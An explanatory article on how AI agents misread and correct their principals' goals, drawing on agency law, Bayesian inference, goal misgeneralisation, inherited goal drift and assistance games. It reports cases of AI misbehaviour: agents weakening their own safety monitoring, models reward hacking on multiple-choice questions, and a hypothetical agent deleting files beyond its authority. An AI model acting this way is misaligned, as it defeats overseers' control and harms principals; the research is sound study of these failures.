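# How an AI agent can detect and correct errors in its own understanding of its principal's goals

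## Principals, goals and what it means to misread them

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions such as searching files, running code, filling in forms and sending messages. The person usually describes what they want in a sentence or two, and the agent infers the rest from context. Sometimes it infers wrongly, and then judges its own work by the same mistaken idea of what the person wants. Researchers in machine learning and robotics study how an agent could discover and correct such a mistake, and there are older, related problems in philosophy and law.

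*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a quarterly report. The agent spends 30 actions building a table before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters (the quarters of the company's accounting year), not calendar quarters. One question at step two would have prevented the wasted work.

Suppose the user is a finance manager whose company starts its accounting year on 1 February. Her third quarter runs from August to October, while the calendar's runs from July to September. The two quarters share two months, so the wrong table looks plausible, and every sum in it is correct. Gulati and colleagues call a gap in an instruction "divergent" when it leads to this kind of result, a valid output that the user did not intend. They distinguish these gaps from those that make the task fail outright and those that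 do no harm.

### Whose goal, and what counts as a goal

An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. AI developers took the term from law and economics. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith apply it to Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the models, and the users of those products. Third parties are not principals, though a model should still give weight to their interests. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar arrangement, a chain of command made up of the company's published rules and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users.

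The finance manager may not be the only principal. The firm that built the reporting tool could have given the agent a standing instruction to use calendar quarters, so that different customers' figures are comparable. Even an agent that understood the manager perfectly might then have to explain why it can't give her the table she wanted. Much of the theory assumes only one person and one agent.

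A goal is what the principal wants the agent to bring about, along with the limits the principal wants it to respect in doing so. The survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found "values", "goals" and "preferences" used interchangeably throughout the literature, although they are different things. The agent's reading of the goal is what it currently believes the principal wants. This reading might be a mathematical function, a set of probabilities, or a line in the agent's plan such as "Q3 = July to September".

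An agent can misread its principal's goals without being disloyal, as the calendar-quarter table shows. Lawyers and economists who study agents worry mostly about self-interest, such as an employee padding expenses. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a legal study, finds only limited, though growing, evidence of self-interest in current AI agents. Reading the goals correctly also doesn't guarantee that an agent will let its principal stop or overrule it, which is a separate property that researchers call corrigibility.

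### Four standards for a correct reading

To judge whether an agent has misread its principal's goals, we need something to compare its interpretation with. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a philosophical paper from DeepMind, distinguishes several candidates, including the instruction as given, the intention behind it, the preferences a person's behaviour reveals, and the preferences the person would have if rational and informed. People often treat these as the same thing because they agree in easy cases.

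A principal's words, intentions, past behavior and needs can point to different goals. Suppose that in early November a manager types, "Please build the revenue report for the third quarter." She means August to October. But after each of the last four reports, she ignored the quarterly table and copied only the latest month into her slides. The report is for a bank that has just changed its terms and now wants revenue for the past twelve months, according to an email she hasn't opened.

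| Standard | What the agent should deliver | The manager's table |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction as worded | What the words ask for, in their ordinary sense | July to September |
| Intention | What she means by them | August to October |
| Revealed preference | What her past choices show she prefers | October alone |
| Informed preference | What she would want if rational and informed | Twelve months to the end of October |

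Gabriel describes a relatively clear consensus among technical researchers against very literal obedience (the top row). He retells the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for. He also cites the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners, in which an agent trained to maximise its score went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

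Serving the intention is better but much harder. Gabriel argues that an AI system may need a complete model of human language and interaction to grasp what someone means, including the institutions and practices, such as the accounting year, that give words their implied meaning. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, calls on models to understand human intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision includes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. But an intention can itself rest on a mistake, as the manager's does.

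An agent can observe its principal's behaviour, but any stretch of behaviour fits many different goals. The manager may copy October's figures because she cares about nothing else, or because October goes into her slides while a colleague reads the full table. Past choices also cover only situations that have come up, which leaves out most emergencies. People also adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's remark that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less. Similarly, the manager might have stopped reading the quarterly table because it was wrong so often. An agent that learned from this to drop the table would be mistaking a response to its own earlier errors for her preference. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment.

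Informed preferences would handle the case of the unopened email, but the agent could no longer rely on observation alone. It would have to correct what it observes using its own theory of what a better-informed manager would think. Someone with all the facts may also still want to hurt others, so Gabriel goes on to two further standards, a person's objective interests and moral values. These bear more on whether an agent should serve a goal than on whether it has understood the goal.

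For a bounded task like the report, it seems sensible for the agent to follow the manager's intention by default and treat the informed preference as a reason to speak up. The agent builds the report for August to October and tells the manager about the bank's email. If it silently switched to twelve months, its reading would match the manager's informed preference but not the intention. Askell and Carlsmith recommend much the same approach to programming work, where a model that notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked about should point them out but need not fix them. They want requests read "neither too literally nor too liberally".

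They also separate a principal's immediate desires and final goals from what they call background desiderata, implicit standards that the person might not mention even if asked to spell out those final goals. Fiscal quarters are an example. If the agent had asked the manager what the report was for, she would have said "the bank", and the agent would have kept building the wrong table.

### What an agent could reasonably have understood

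Courts have long dealt with human agents who misunderstand their principals, and they use a different test. Under American agency law, as summarised in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority to act when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said and done, that the principal wants it to. The section on interpretation, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), has two steps. If the agent knows that the principal gives a word a particular meaning, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the word has the meaning that a reasonable person in the agent's position would give it in context, including any circumstances the agent has notice of.

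In the report example, if the agent knows that "third quarter" means August to October in this company, a table for the calendar quarter is unreasonable, even if it fits the dictionary definition. If the agent does not know this, but last year's report sits in the same folder with fiscal-year headings, it probably has notice. If nothing it could see mentions an accounting year, the calendar reading may well be reasonable, but it is still wrong. The legal test depends on the agent's evidence, while the standards in the table depend on the principal. An agent can therefore in principle check whether its reading is reasonable by reviewing its own evidence, but it cannot check in the same way whether the reading is true.

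Two details of the law apply well to AI agents. First, an agent's authority can have limits that nobody has stated. Open Casebook describes a 2018 case in which the court held that an attorney hired for tax and estate planning had acted without authority in signing an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form. Second, authority ends when new circumstances should reasonably lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer consent. By analogy, an AI agent that opens a file at action 12 and finds that the year starts on 1 February cannot keep relying on what looked reasonable at action 1.

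Kolt uses these rules to describe authority as a continuing process of interpretation, in which the agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants and sometimes has a duty to ask. He also notes that a principal may be vague on purpose because she trusts the agent's training more than her own ability to foresee every case, so the agent doesn't need to ask about every gap.

The comparison remains an analogy. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook chapter on agency law, states that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. Duties that depend on what an agent "knows" or "should know" are also awkward to apply to a machine because, according to Kolt, how to uncover an AI agent's knowledge is an open scientific question.

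### The vocabulary of goal inference

Researchers who build agents that infer goals mostly use probability theory to put these ideas in a form a computer can use. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. For the manager's report, it might give a high number to a table covering August to October, a lower number to a table with the right months but the wrong currency, and a number near zero to a table covering July to September.

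*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that a reward function can represent any of Gabriel's standards, and that the way the agent learns it determines which one. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, is designed to capture revealed preferences. Methods that try to remove the effects of people's cognitive biases come closer to informed preferences.

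The *hypothesis space* is the set of possible goals that the agent can consider. Its *prior* is the probability it gives each goal before seeing a piece of evidence. The *likelihood* is how probable that evidence would be if a given goal were the true one. For example, the manager is likely to say "don't forget October" if she wants fiscal quarters, and unlikely to say it if she wants calendar quarters. The agent multiplies each goal's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the *posterior*, the agent's probabilities after taking the evidence into account.

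To calculate likelihoods, the agent needs a model of how people behave. A common assumption is that they are *noisily rational*, meaning they choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. A manager who wants fiscal quarters will usually object to a table that uses calendar quarters, but sometimes she will be busy and let it pass. If the agent assumed she would always object, a single lapse would make it permanently rule out her true goal.

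An agent built on a language model seldom keeps an explicit list of possible goals with a probability for each. Its interpretation of what the principal wants may appear only in a sentence in its notes, or only in the code it writes. The terms "hypothesis space" and "prior" still apply. The hypothesis space is roughly the range of interpretations the model would come up with, and the prior is reflected in the one it picks by default.

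### Three kinds of error

One wrong table can come from three different faults, and what cures one of them may do nothing for another.

The agent may have the true goal among its candidates but give it *too little probability*. It knows that companies can have their own accounting years, but most reports it has seen followed the calendar year, so it considers that more likely. Ordinary evidence, such as the manager's remark about October or the answer to a direct question, will correct this.

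The true goal may also be *missing from the hypothesis space*. Suppose the agent's candidates differ in currency, layout and year, but all assume calendar quarters. The manager looks at the draft and writes, "October is missing." None of the candidates explains this well, but their probabilities must still add up to one, so her correction makes the agent more confident in the least bad explanation, which is also false. It concludes that she wants the fourth quarter too, and adds a fourth-quarter column with a single month filled in. The agent can't infer that she meant fiscal quarters because it gave them a starting probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood is zero.

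The remaining fault is in *how the agent interprets the evidence*. The agent may consider both kinds of quarter and start out undecided, but treat silence as approval. It sends the manager a calendar draft, she does not open it, and the agent counts this in favour of the calendar. It becomes more confident with each further day of silence. Observing her for longer does not help if the agent keeps interpreting her behaviour by the same rule. Gabriel notes that it may be impossible to infer a goal from behaviour without controversial assumptions about human rationality.

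The agent's description of its own actions can be wrong in the same way. Suppose the agent has correctly concluded that its manager wants fiscal quarters. It builds a table from a column named "fiscal_quarter" and logs the table as fiscal, but someone filled that column with calendar quarters years ago. The manager writes, "These are the wrong quarters." She is right, and the agent understands her sentence. But because it believes the table shows fiscal quarters, it concludes that she wanted calendar quarters and abandons its correct reading of her goal. Statisticians use the word *misspecification* for both this kind of fault and the missing goal, since in both cases the defect is in the model the agent uses to interpret its evidence.

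## How agents come to hold mistaken or inherited goals

The agent in the quarterly-report example misread a single request. Other agents start work with the wrong goal because of how developers trained them or because they took over a job from another agent, and sometimes the principal causes the mistake.

### Correct rewards, wrong goal

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind reported that an agent had learned the wrong goal from correct rewards. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changed every episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, it often shared the world with an "expert" bot that visited the spheres in the right order. Copying the expert was easier than finding the order by trial and error, so the agent learned to copy it.

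The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, kept losing reward, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe its own rewards, so it had evidence that something was wrong. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues explain in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022) that nobody designed this failure. It arose during earlier work on how agents learn from one another.

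*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as one where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. In one example, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "visit them in the order the other bot shows you" earned the same reward in training. Which goal a network learns in such a case depends on what its design makes easy to learn, and on chance. In the CoastRunners boat race, by contrast, the score itself rewarded the wrong thing.

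An agent's habit of asking questions can go wrong in the same way. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked examples of expressions such as "j + o − 6", in which the model had to ask the user for two unknown values. When they gave it "6 + 2", it asked, "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering, whether or not it needed to.

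They also imagine an assistant that schedules a woman's social life. She has always met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant learns to book restaurants. When a pandemic begins, the assistant knows that she would now prefer a video call, but it keeps suggesting restaurants and tries to persuade her to go to one. Telling an agent what you want may therefore not be enough, because it can know what its principal prefers and still pursue something else.

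Later experiments looked at how often training has to include situations where the two goals conflict. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" worked almost as well as "go to the cheese". Suppose the best possible score in any maze is 1, and the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training is never perfect, and if it allows a shortfall of that size, it may produce a mouse that pursues either goal.

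Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three games. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the right and wrong goals called for different behavior in about 10% of the training levels. In the third, 1% was enough. The researchers also tried a method that seeks out levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. They proved that an ideal version would prevent the error, and the versions they built usually needed fewer levels where the goals differed than ordinary training did. But in the most complex game, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimates of the best possible score were wrong.

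Developers usually train language models in several stages, and a goal learned in an early stage can persist through later ones. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Most learned one target and then a second. The agents then chose between pairs of shapes, many of them unfamiliar. Their preferences were fairly consistent, and shape usually mattered more than colour. A preference for features of the first target survived the second stage, even when those features no longer earned any reward. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents grew to rely on it more and learned less about the second target's new features.

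A language model may work out the right answer and still act on the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) trained models on multiple-choice maths questions where the right answer was always option A, then shuffled the options. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A about 99% of the time and got 26% of the questions right, against 67% for a copy trained on shuffled options. In a 3-billion-parameter version, an AI judge found that in about two thirds of cases the reasoning supported the right answer but the model picked a wrong option. A simpler check, which looked for the right final number in the reasoning, put this at 19%.

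Larger Qwen models mostly did not adopt the shortcut. Further training on shuffled questions fixed some of the affected models, but two of the three 1.5-billion-parameter runs still chose A about 84% of the time on questions from other subjects. Anyone checking these models' goals by reading their reasoning could easily have missed the problem.

### Goals taken over from another agent

An agent can also pick up a goal after training, from the record of the work it is continuing. A long job may pass from one model or session to another, along with a transcript of the work so far. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that takes over from a weaker one returns to the goal it was supposed to have.

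Their agents managed the portfolio of a fictional hedge fund. The system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a model, told them to maximise profit. Emails and news items then pressed them to cut emissions instead, and no investment served both goals. Menon and colleagues measured how far an agent had drifted from its goal with this formula:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) ÷ total budget

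Drift ranges from 0, when all the money follows the goal, to 1, when none does. An agent that holds $80 million of its $100 million budget in profitable stocks and $20 million in low-emission stocks has a drift of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2.

Under pressure alone, the newer models kept pursuing profit for all 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations, while GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker OpenAI model, drifted from that goal. The researchers then had each newer model continue, for ten steps, a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reason at length before acting, usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it.

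Earlier work with the same simulation had attributed drift mainly to pattern-matching. A language model tends to continue the patterns in its context, and here the context contained 30 steps of someone else's mistakes.

In a harder test, the system prompt told the agent to minimise emissions for the first 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and ten steps of the second before a newer model took over. Most of the newer models recognised that the goal was now profit and put new money into profitable stocks. But they kept the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought, even though the prompt told them to use the whole budget.

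The researchers also had each model take over from itself. After it had pursued profit for 15 steps, they changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions without announcing the change. Standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently failed to switch.

| Model | Returned to profit after the first takeover | Returned to profit after the 32-step takeover | Switched when the system prompt changed | Obeyed the system prompt over the user |
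|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Consistently | Consistently | Yes | Always |
| GPT-5-mini | Consistently | Not consistently | Yes | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Not consistently | Not consistently | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not consistently | Not consistently | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Not consistently | Not consistently | Yes | Sometimes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not consistently | Not consistently | No | Rarely |
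| Qwen3-235B | Not consistently | Not consistently | No | Often |

The last column comes from a separate test of the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a developer's system prompt outranks a user's message. The goal was profit in the system prompt and low emissions in the user message right after it. Models that followed the hierarchy did not always resist drift, although both require sticking to the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did well on both, but Qwen3-235B came next on the hierarchy test and was among the most prone to drift. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user, yet still switched correctly when the system prompt changed. Seven model versions from 2025 are too few to settle how strong the link is, but a developer who wants to know whether a model will inherit drift should probably test that directly.

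GPT-5-mini's performance went from imperfect to consistent when the system prompt made clear that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Most other models improved only slightly or not at all.

Whether models recovered also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room in which the system prompt told agents to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pressured them to put the sickest first. In this setting, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than trading stocks, though the models' own leanings on insurance and medical need may also have affected the result.

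### When the principal misjudges the agent

Someone who gives an agent a goal has to predict what the agent will do with it, and that prediction can be wrong. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) illustrate this in *Expectation Alignment* with an example of two buttons. One takes the agent to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the agent can do nothing more after pressing either. A supervisor wants the safe state and believes the left button leads there, but the right button does. The agent knows which is which.

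The supervisor has to express her wish as a reward function, which in this example can only reward the agent for pressing a button. L is the reward for the left button and R is the reward for the right. She will accept a reward function only if she expects it to lead to the safe state, and she thinks the left button is safe, so she needs L to be greater than R. But the agent will press the right button only if R is greater than L, and no pair of numbers meets both conditions. Equal rewards fail too, because the agent might then press either button.

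The supervisor knows exactly which outcome she wants, and the agent can produce it. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that looking for her one "true" reward function, as the inverse reward design method does, makes no sense here because, from her point of view, she has already written it. The agent should instead look for her expectations, which are to reach the safe state and avoid the unsafe one. These stay the same no matter what each button does. Mechergui and Sreedharan call a reward function misspecified if an agent could follow it perfectly and still violate one of the person's expectations.

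The example depends on rewarding actions. If the supervisor could reward the agent for being in the safe state, it would press right and she would get what she wanted, even though she expected it to press left. This is a good reason to describe goals as outcomes where possible. But people also leave out outcomes they think can't happen. Someone who doesn't know that a robot can jump onto the table won't think to tell it not to.

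Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the agent work backwards from the reward function to what the supervisor would have expected it to produce, given her beliefs. If every plan that is optimal under those beliefs passes through a certain state, she may want the agent to reach it, and if none does, she may want the agent to avoid it. The agent then looks for a plan that works in the real world and respects all these possible wishes. It asks her about particular states only if it can't find one.

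In tests on small grid worlds, the new method asked about one to fourteen questions on average, depending on the grid's type and size, and it guarantees that any plan it settles on meets the person's expectations. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which asked no questions, violated between one and six expectations on average. But the new method had a large advantage because the researchers told it what the person believed, which an agent in an office or a home would have to find out.

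An agent may learn about its user's goal even from instructions it can't follow. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's *Goal Alignment* (2024), a user asks a robot for tea and tells it to fetch a ladder, climb up and get the good tea leaves. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot can still work out that the plan would have produced tea made with the good leaves and left a ladder next to the cupboard. It can then look for another way to get the leaves, and ask whether the user wants the ladder there.

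### When the principal is wrong about the task

A programmer gets an error because Python can't find a package. He assumes the package is missing and asks an agent to reinstall it. The package is installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, a separate setup with its own packages. The agent reinstalls the package as he asked, and the error comes back.

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 390 test cases covering software, education, culture and personal preferences. In one, a home cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. One model suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to help it mix, while another explained that the paste shouldn't go into the pot at all.

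The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 100 by how many checklist items it met. When they simply asked GPT-5.6-Sol to help the user, it averaged 24. When they told it to work out the user's beliefs and background and use them in its solution, it averaged 37. When it could also draw on ten turns of earlier interaction, it reached 68.

Asking the model to reason step by step, without mentioning the user's beliefs, raised its average only to 26. When Ruan and colleagues gave models descriptions of a different user's beliefs, the models' scores fell. The improvement seems to come from understanding the particular user, not just from thinking for longer.

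Models also seem to infer more about users than they act on. On the software cases, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 57 when asked what the user believed, but 24 when asked separately to solve the problem. The two scores use different checklists, so the comparison is rough. Language models wrote the cases and graded the answers, though human graders agreed with the AI grader on more than 80% of a sample.

Ruan and colleagues had software experts read 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents. In 47 of them, the user's instructions were incomplete, incorrect or both. All 47 required the agent to do more than follow the instructions literally, but in 22 the agent did only that. In another 16, it asked for clarification without questioning the user's mistaken view of the problem. It recognised what was missing or wrong and dealt with it in only nine. The sample included only conversations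 with more than eight turns, so it may overstate how often users give faulty instructions.

### Reading too much into an instruction

An agent can also infer more from a request than its principal meant. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed two cases in October 2026 in which agents considered whether to preserve safety monitoring, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it.

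The limits of an agent's authority may go unstated, as they did for the attorney who signed the arbitration agreement. If an agent preparing a revenue report assumes that anything the manager hasn't forbidden is allowed, it might delete last year's sales files to "tidy up".

### Which kind of error each source produces

Goal misgeneralisation is the closest case to an agent whose hypothesis space excludes the true goal. The sphere agent kept following the anti-expert no matter how much reward it lost, as if no other goal were possible. The models that learned to choose A are a less clear case, because they often still reached the right answer in their reasoning.

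When the principal is mistaken about the agent or the task, the agent misinterprets the evidence by treating a reward function or a request as if the person who gave it had understood the situation. Repeating the request won't help, because it is based on the same false belief each time.

An agent that reads too much permission into an instruction has usually given the narrower reading too little probability. In inherited drift, the models seem more likely to have misinterpreted the evidence, by treating their predecessor's trades as a guide to what the principal wanted. The right goal was still in the system prompt, and many of the models could identify it. If the problem had been that they gave this goal too little probability, a clearer prompt should have helped more than it did. The models that named the right goal and still held on to the wrong stocks were also failing to act on a correct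 reading.

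## Inferring a goal from what the principal says and does

An agent can learn about its goal from whatever its principal says or does, but only if it treats the goal as unknown.

Suppose the agent preparing the quarterly report starts out 70% sure that the manager wants calendar quarters and 30% sure that she wants fiscal ones. She then opens a file covering February to April, which is her company's first fiscal quarter but straddles two calendar quarters. The agent estimates that she would open this file with probability 0.6 if she wanted fiscal quarters, and 0.1 if she wanted calendar quarters.

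| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar quarters | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Fiscal quarters | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

The two products add up to 0.25, and dividing each by 0.25 gives the posterior. Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, so 0.06 and 0.01 would have given the same answer.

If she then opened a file covering May to July, and the agent used the same likelihoods again, its probability for fiscal quarters would rise to 0.94. That would probably be too high. People who open one file in a folder often open the next one for the same reason, so the second file is weaker evidence than the first.

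### A formula for imperfect choices

The agent needs some way to arrive at numbers like 0.1 and 0.6. Most researchers use a formula for noisily rational choice, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write in roughly this form:

P(choice, given a reward function) = exp(β × reward of that choice) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The rationality parameter, β, controls how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best one.

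Suppose the agent thinks the manager is equally likely to want fiscal or calendar quarters, and it shows her a draft that uses calendar quarters. If she wants fiscal quarters, objecting is worth 1 to her and staying silent is worth 0. If she wants calendar quarters, objecting is worth 0 and staying silent is worth 1.

| β | Chance that she objects if she wants fiscal quarters | Agent's probability for fiscal quarters if she stays silent |
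|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

At β = 10, a single missed reply is enough to make the agent nearly rule out what she wants. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) proves that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A low estimate of β is therefore safer than a high one, though at β = 0 the agent learns nothing. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), developers who train language models on human feedback usually fix β at a single value. The paper proposes varying β so that less reliable judgements count for less.

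The formula also requires a list of options. Jeon and colleagues apply it to behaviour that doesn't look like a choice by working out what else the person could have done. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that she prefers it to stop rather than do what it was about to do. (A separate model, the off-switch game, covers whether the robot would let her reach the switch.) A neat row of shoes by the door is also evidence of what someone wants, because somebody took the trouble to line them up.

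But the agent can be wrong about what alternatives the manager had. If she had permission to open only the February-to-April file, her opening it is no evidence about quarters.

### Treating a stated goal as evidence

A written goal is also something a person chose, and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it that way. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to cross dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours dirt over grass. It doesn't occur to her that the robot might meet lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it. A robot that takes the function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

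Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice tested her reward function, at least in her head, on the terrain she had in mind. The better the behaviour it produces there, judged by what she truly wants, the more likely she is to write it:

P(stated reward, given true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". V is the average true reward of the behaviour that the stated reward function produces in the environment Alice had in mind. This is the noisily rational formula again, with reward functions as the options. Bayes' rule turns it around:

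P(true reward, given stated reward) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β × V) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of exp(β × V) over every reward function Alice could have written. Dividing by it stops the robot from favouring candidates that score everything highly. Calculating Z exactly would mean working out how a robot would behave under each function, so the researchers approximate it. In one version, the robot acts as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that Alice's function produces on her map, where β is larger if the robot trusts her more as a designer.

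Because Alice's map has no lava, a true reward function that penalises lava leads to the same V as one that ignores it, and the robot can't tell which she has in mind. It has learned a lot about dirt and grass, but it is as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

A robot that is unsure how Alice values lava may still cross it. Suppose it thinks a square of lava could be worth −1, 0 or +1 to her, all equally likely. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward treats lava as harmless and takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case instead. It samples reward functions from its posterior, scores each route by the least favourable ones, and takes the route with the best score. Under this method, the robot counts lava as −1 and goes round it.

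The researchers also tested robots that had no lava detector, only 50 sensor readings for each square. The inferring robot still avoided lava much more often than the literal one when Alice's reward function used the raw readings. Both robots did worse when the squares were first labelled by a classifier that could label squares only as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The labels made it harder for the inferring robot to work out which reward functions fitted the behaviour Alice expected, and how uncertain to be about them.

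The same reasoning applies to a standing instruction. Suppose the firm that built the reporting tool told the agent to use calendar quarters, but had tested it only with customers whose accounting year starts in January. "Use calendar quarters" and "use the customer's own quarters" would have produced identical tables in every test. So the instruction is weak evidence of which rule the firm meant for a customer whose year starts in February.

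A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the robot's uncertainty to choose questions for the designer. Their method also assumes that the designer can roughly predict what her reward function will make the robot do, which was not true of the supervisor who was wrong about which button was safe.

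### Assistance games: teaching and asking

In these examples the agent learns from the principal's behaviour but takes no part in it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with learning this way. First, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted her reward function as its own would want coffee. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal to get her what she wants. Second, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher explains the steps and shows where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil asks what the steam button does.

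They propose a model that allows for this, now known as an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a machine, and consists of:

- the possible states of the world, and the actions each player can take
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a set of possible goals, written θ (theta), and a reward function that depends on θ
- the probability of each starting state and goal, and a discount factor that sets how much future rewards count

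Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows θ. This gives the human a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, without anyone programming either behaviour.

One of their examples shows why a human might deliberately choose a second-best action. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, but the robot initially knows only that θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items first, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

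Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot expecting her to behave like this would learn only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she made one of each instead, she would give up 0.02, but the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

A robot that assumes the human is acting as if alone may even leave her with no way to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a structure that needs two more blocks, one from the human and then one from the robot. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants A, so she puts her block at the side. The robot reasons that someone who wanted A would always do this, and that someone who wanted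 B would do it half the time. If its prior for A is b, then:

P(A, given a block at the side) = b ÷ (b + (1 − b) ÷ 2) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, the posterior probability of A is 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the principal had put her block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side and still completed B. Whenever b is below one third, she can't get shape A with any move, however rational the robot assumes she is.

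The result changes if the robot assumes that she considered how it would interpret her move. Someone who wanted B could have avoided confusion by placing her block on top, so the robot concludes from a block at the side that she wants A. It reaches this conclusion whatever its prior, but it relies on a stronger assumption about her. If she wanted B and put her block at the side without considering the robot's interpretation, she would get A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that even when the assumption is wrong, the robot is at least more responsive to what she does.

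### From a handful of goals to whole houses

Early assistance games had about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. In it, a person builds a house in a version of the computer game Minecraft, following a plan that the assistant can't see. The assistant watches and can also place or break blocks. Each correct change earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

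A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Most blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. Its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan.

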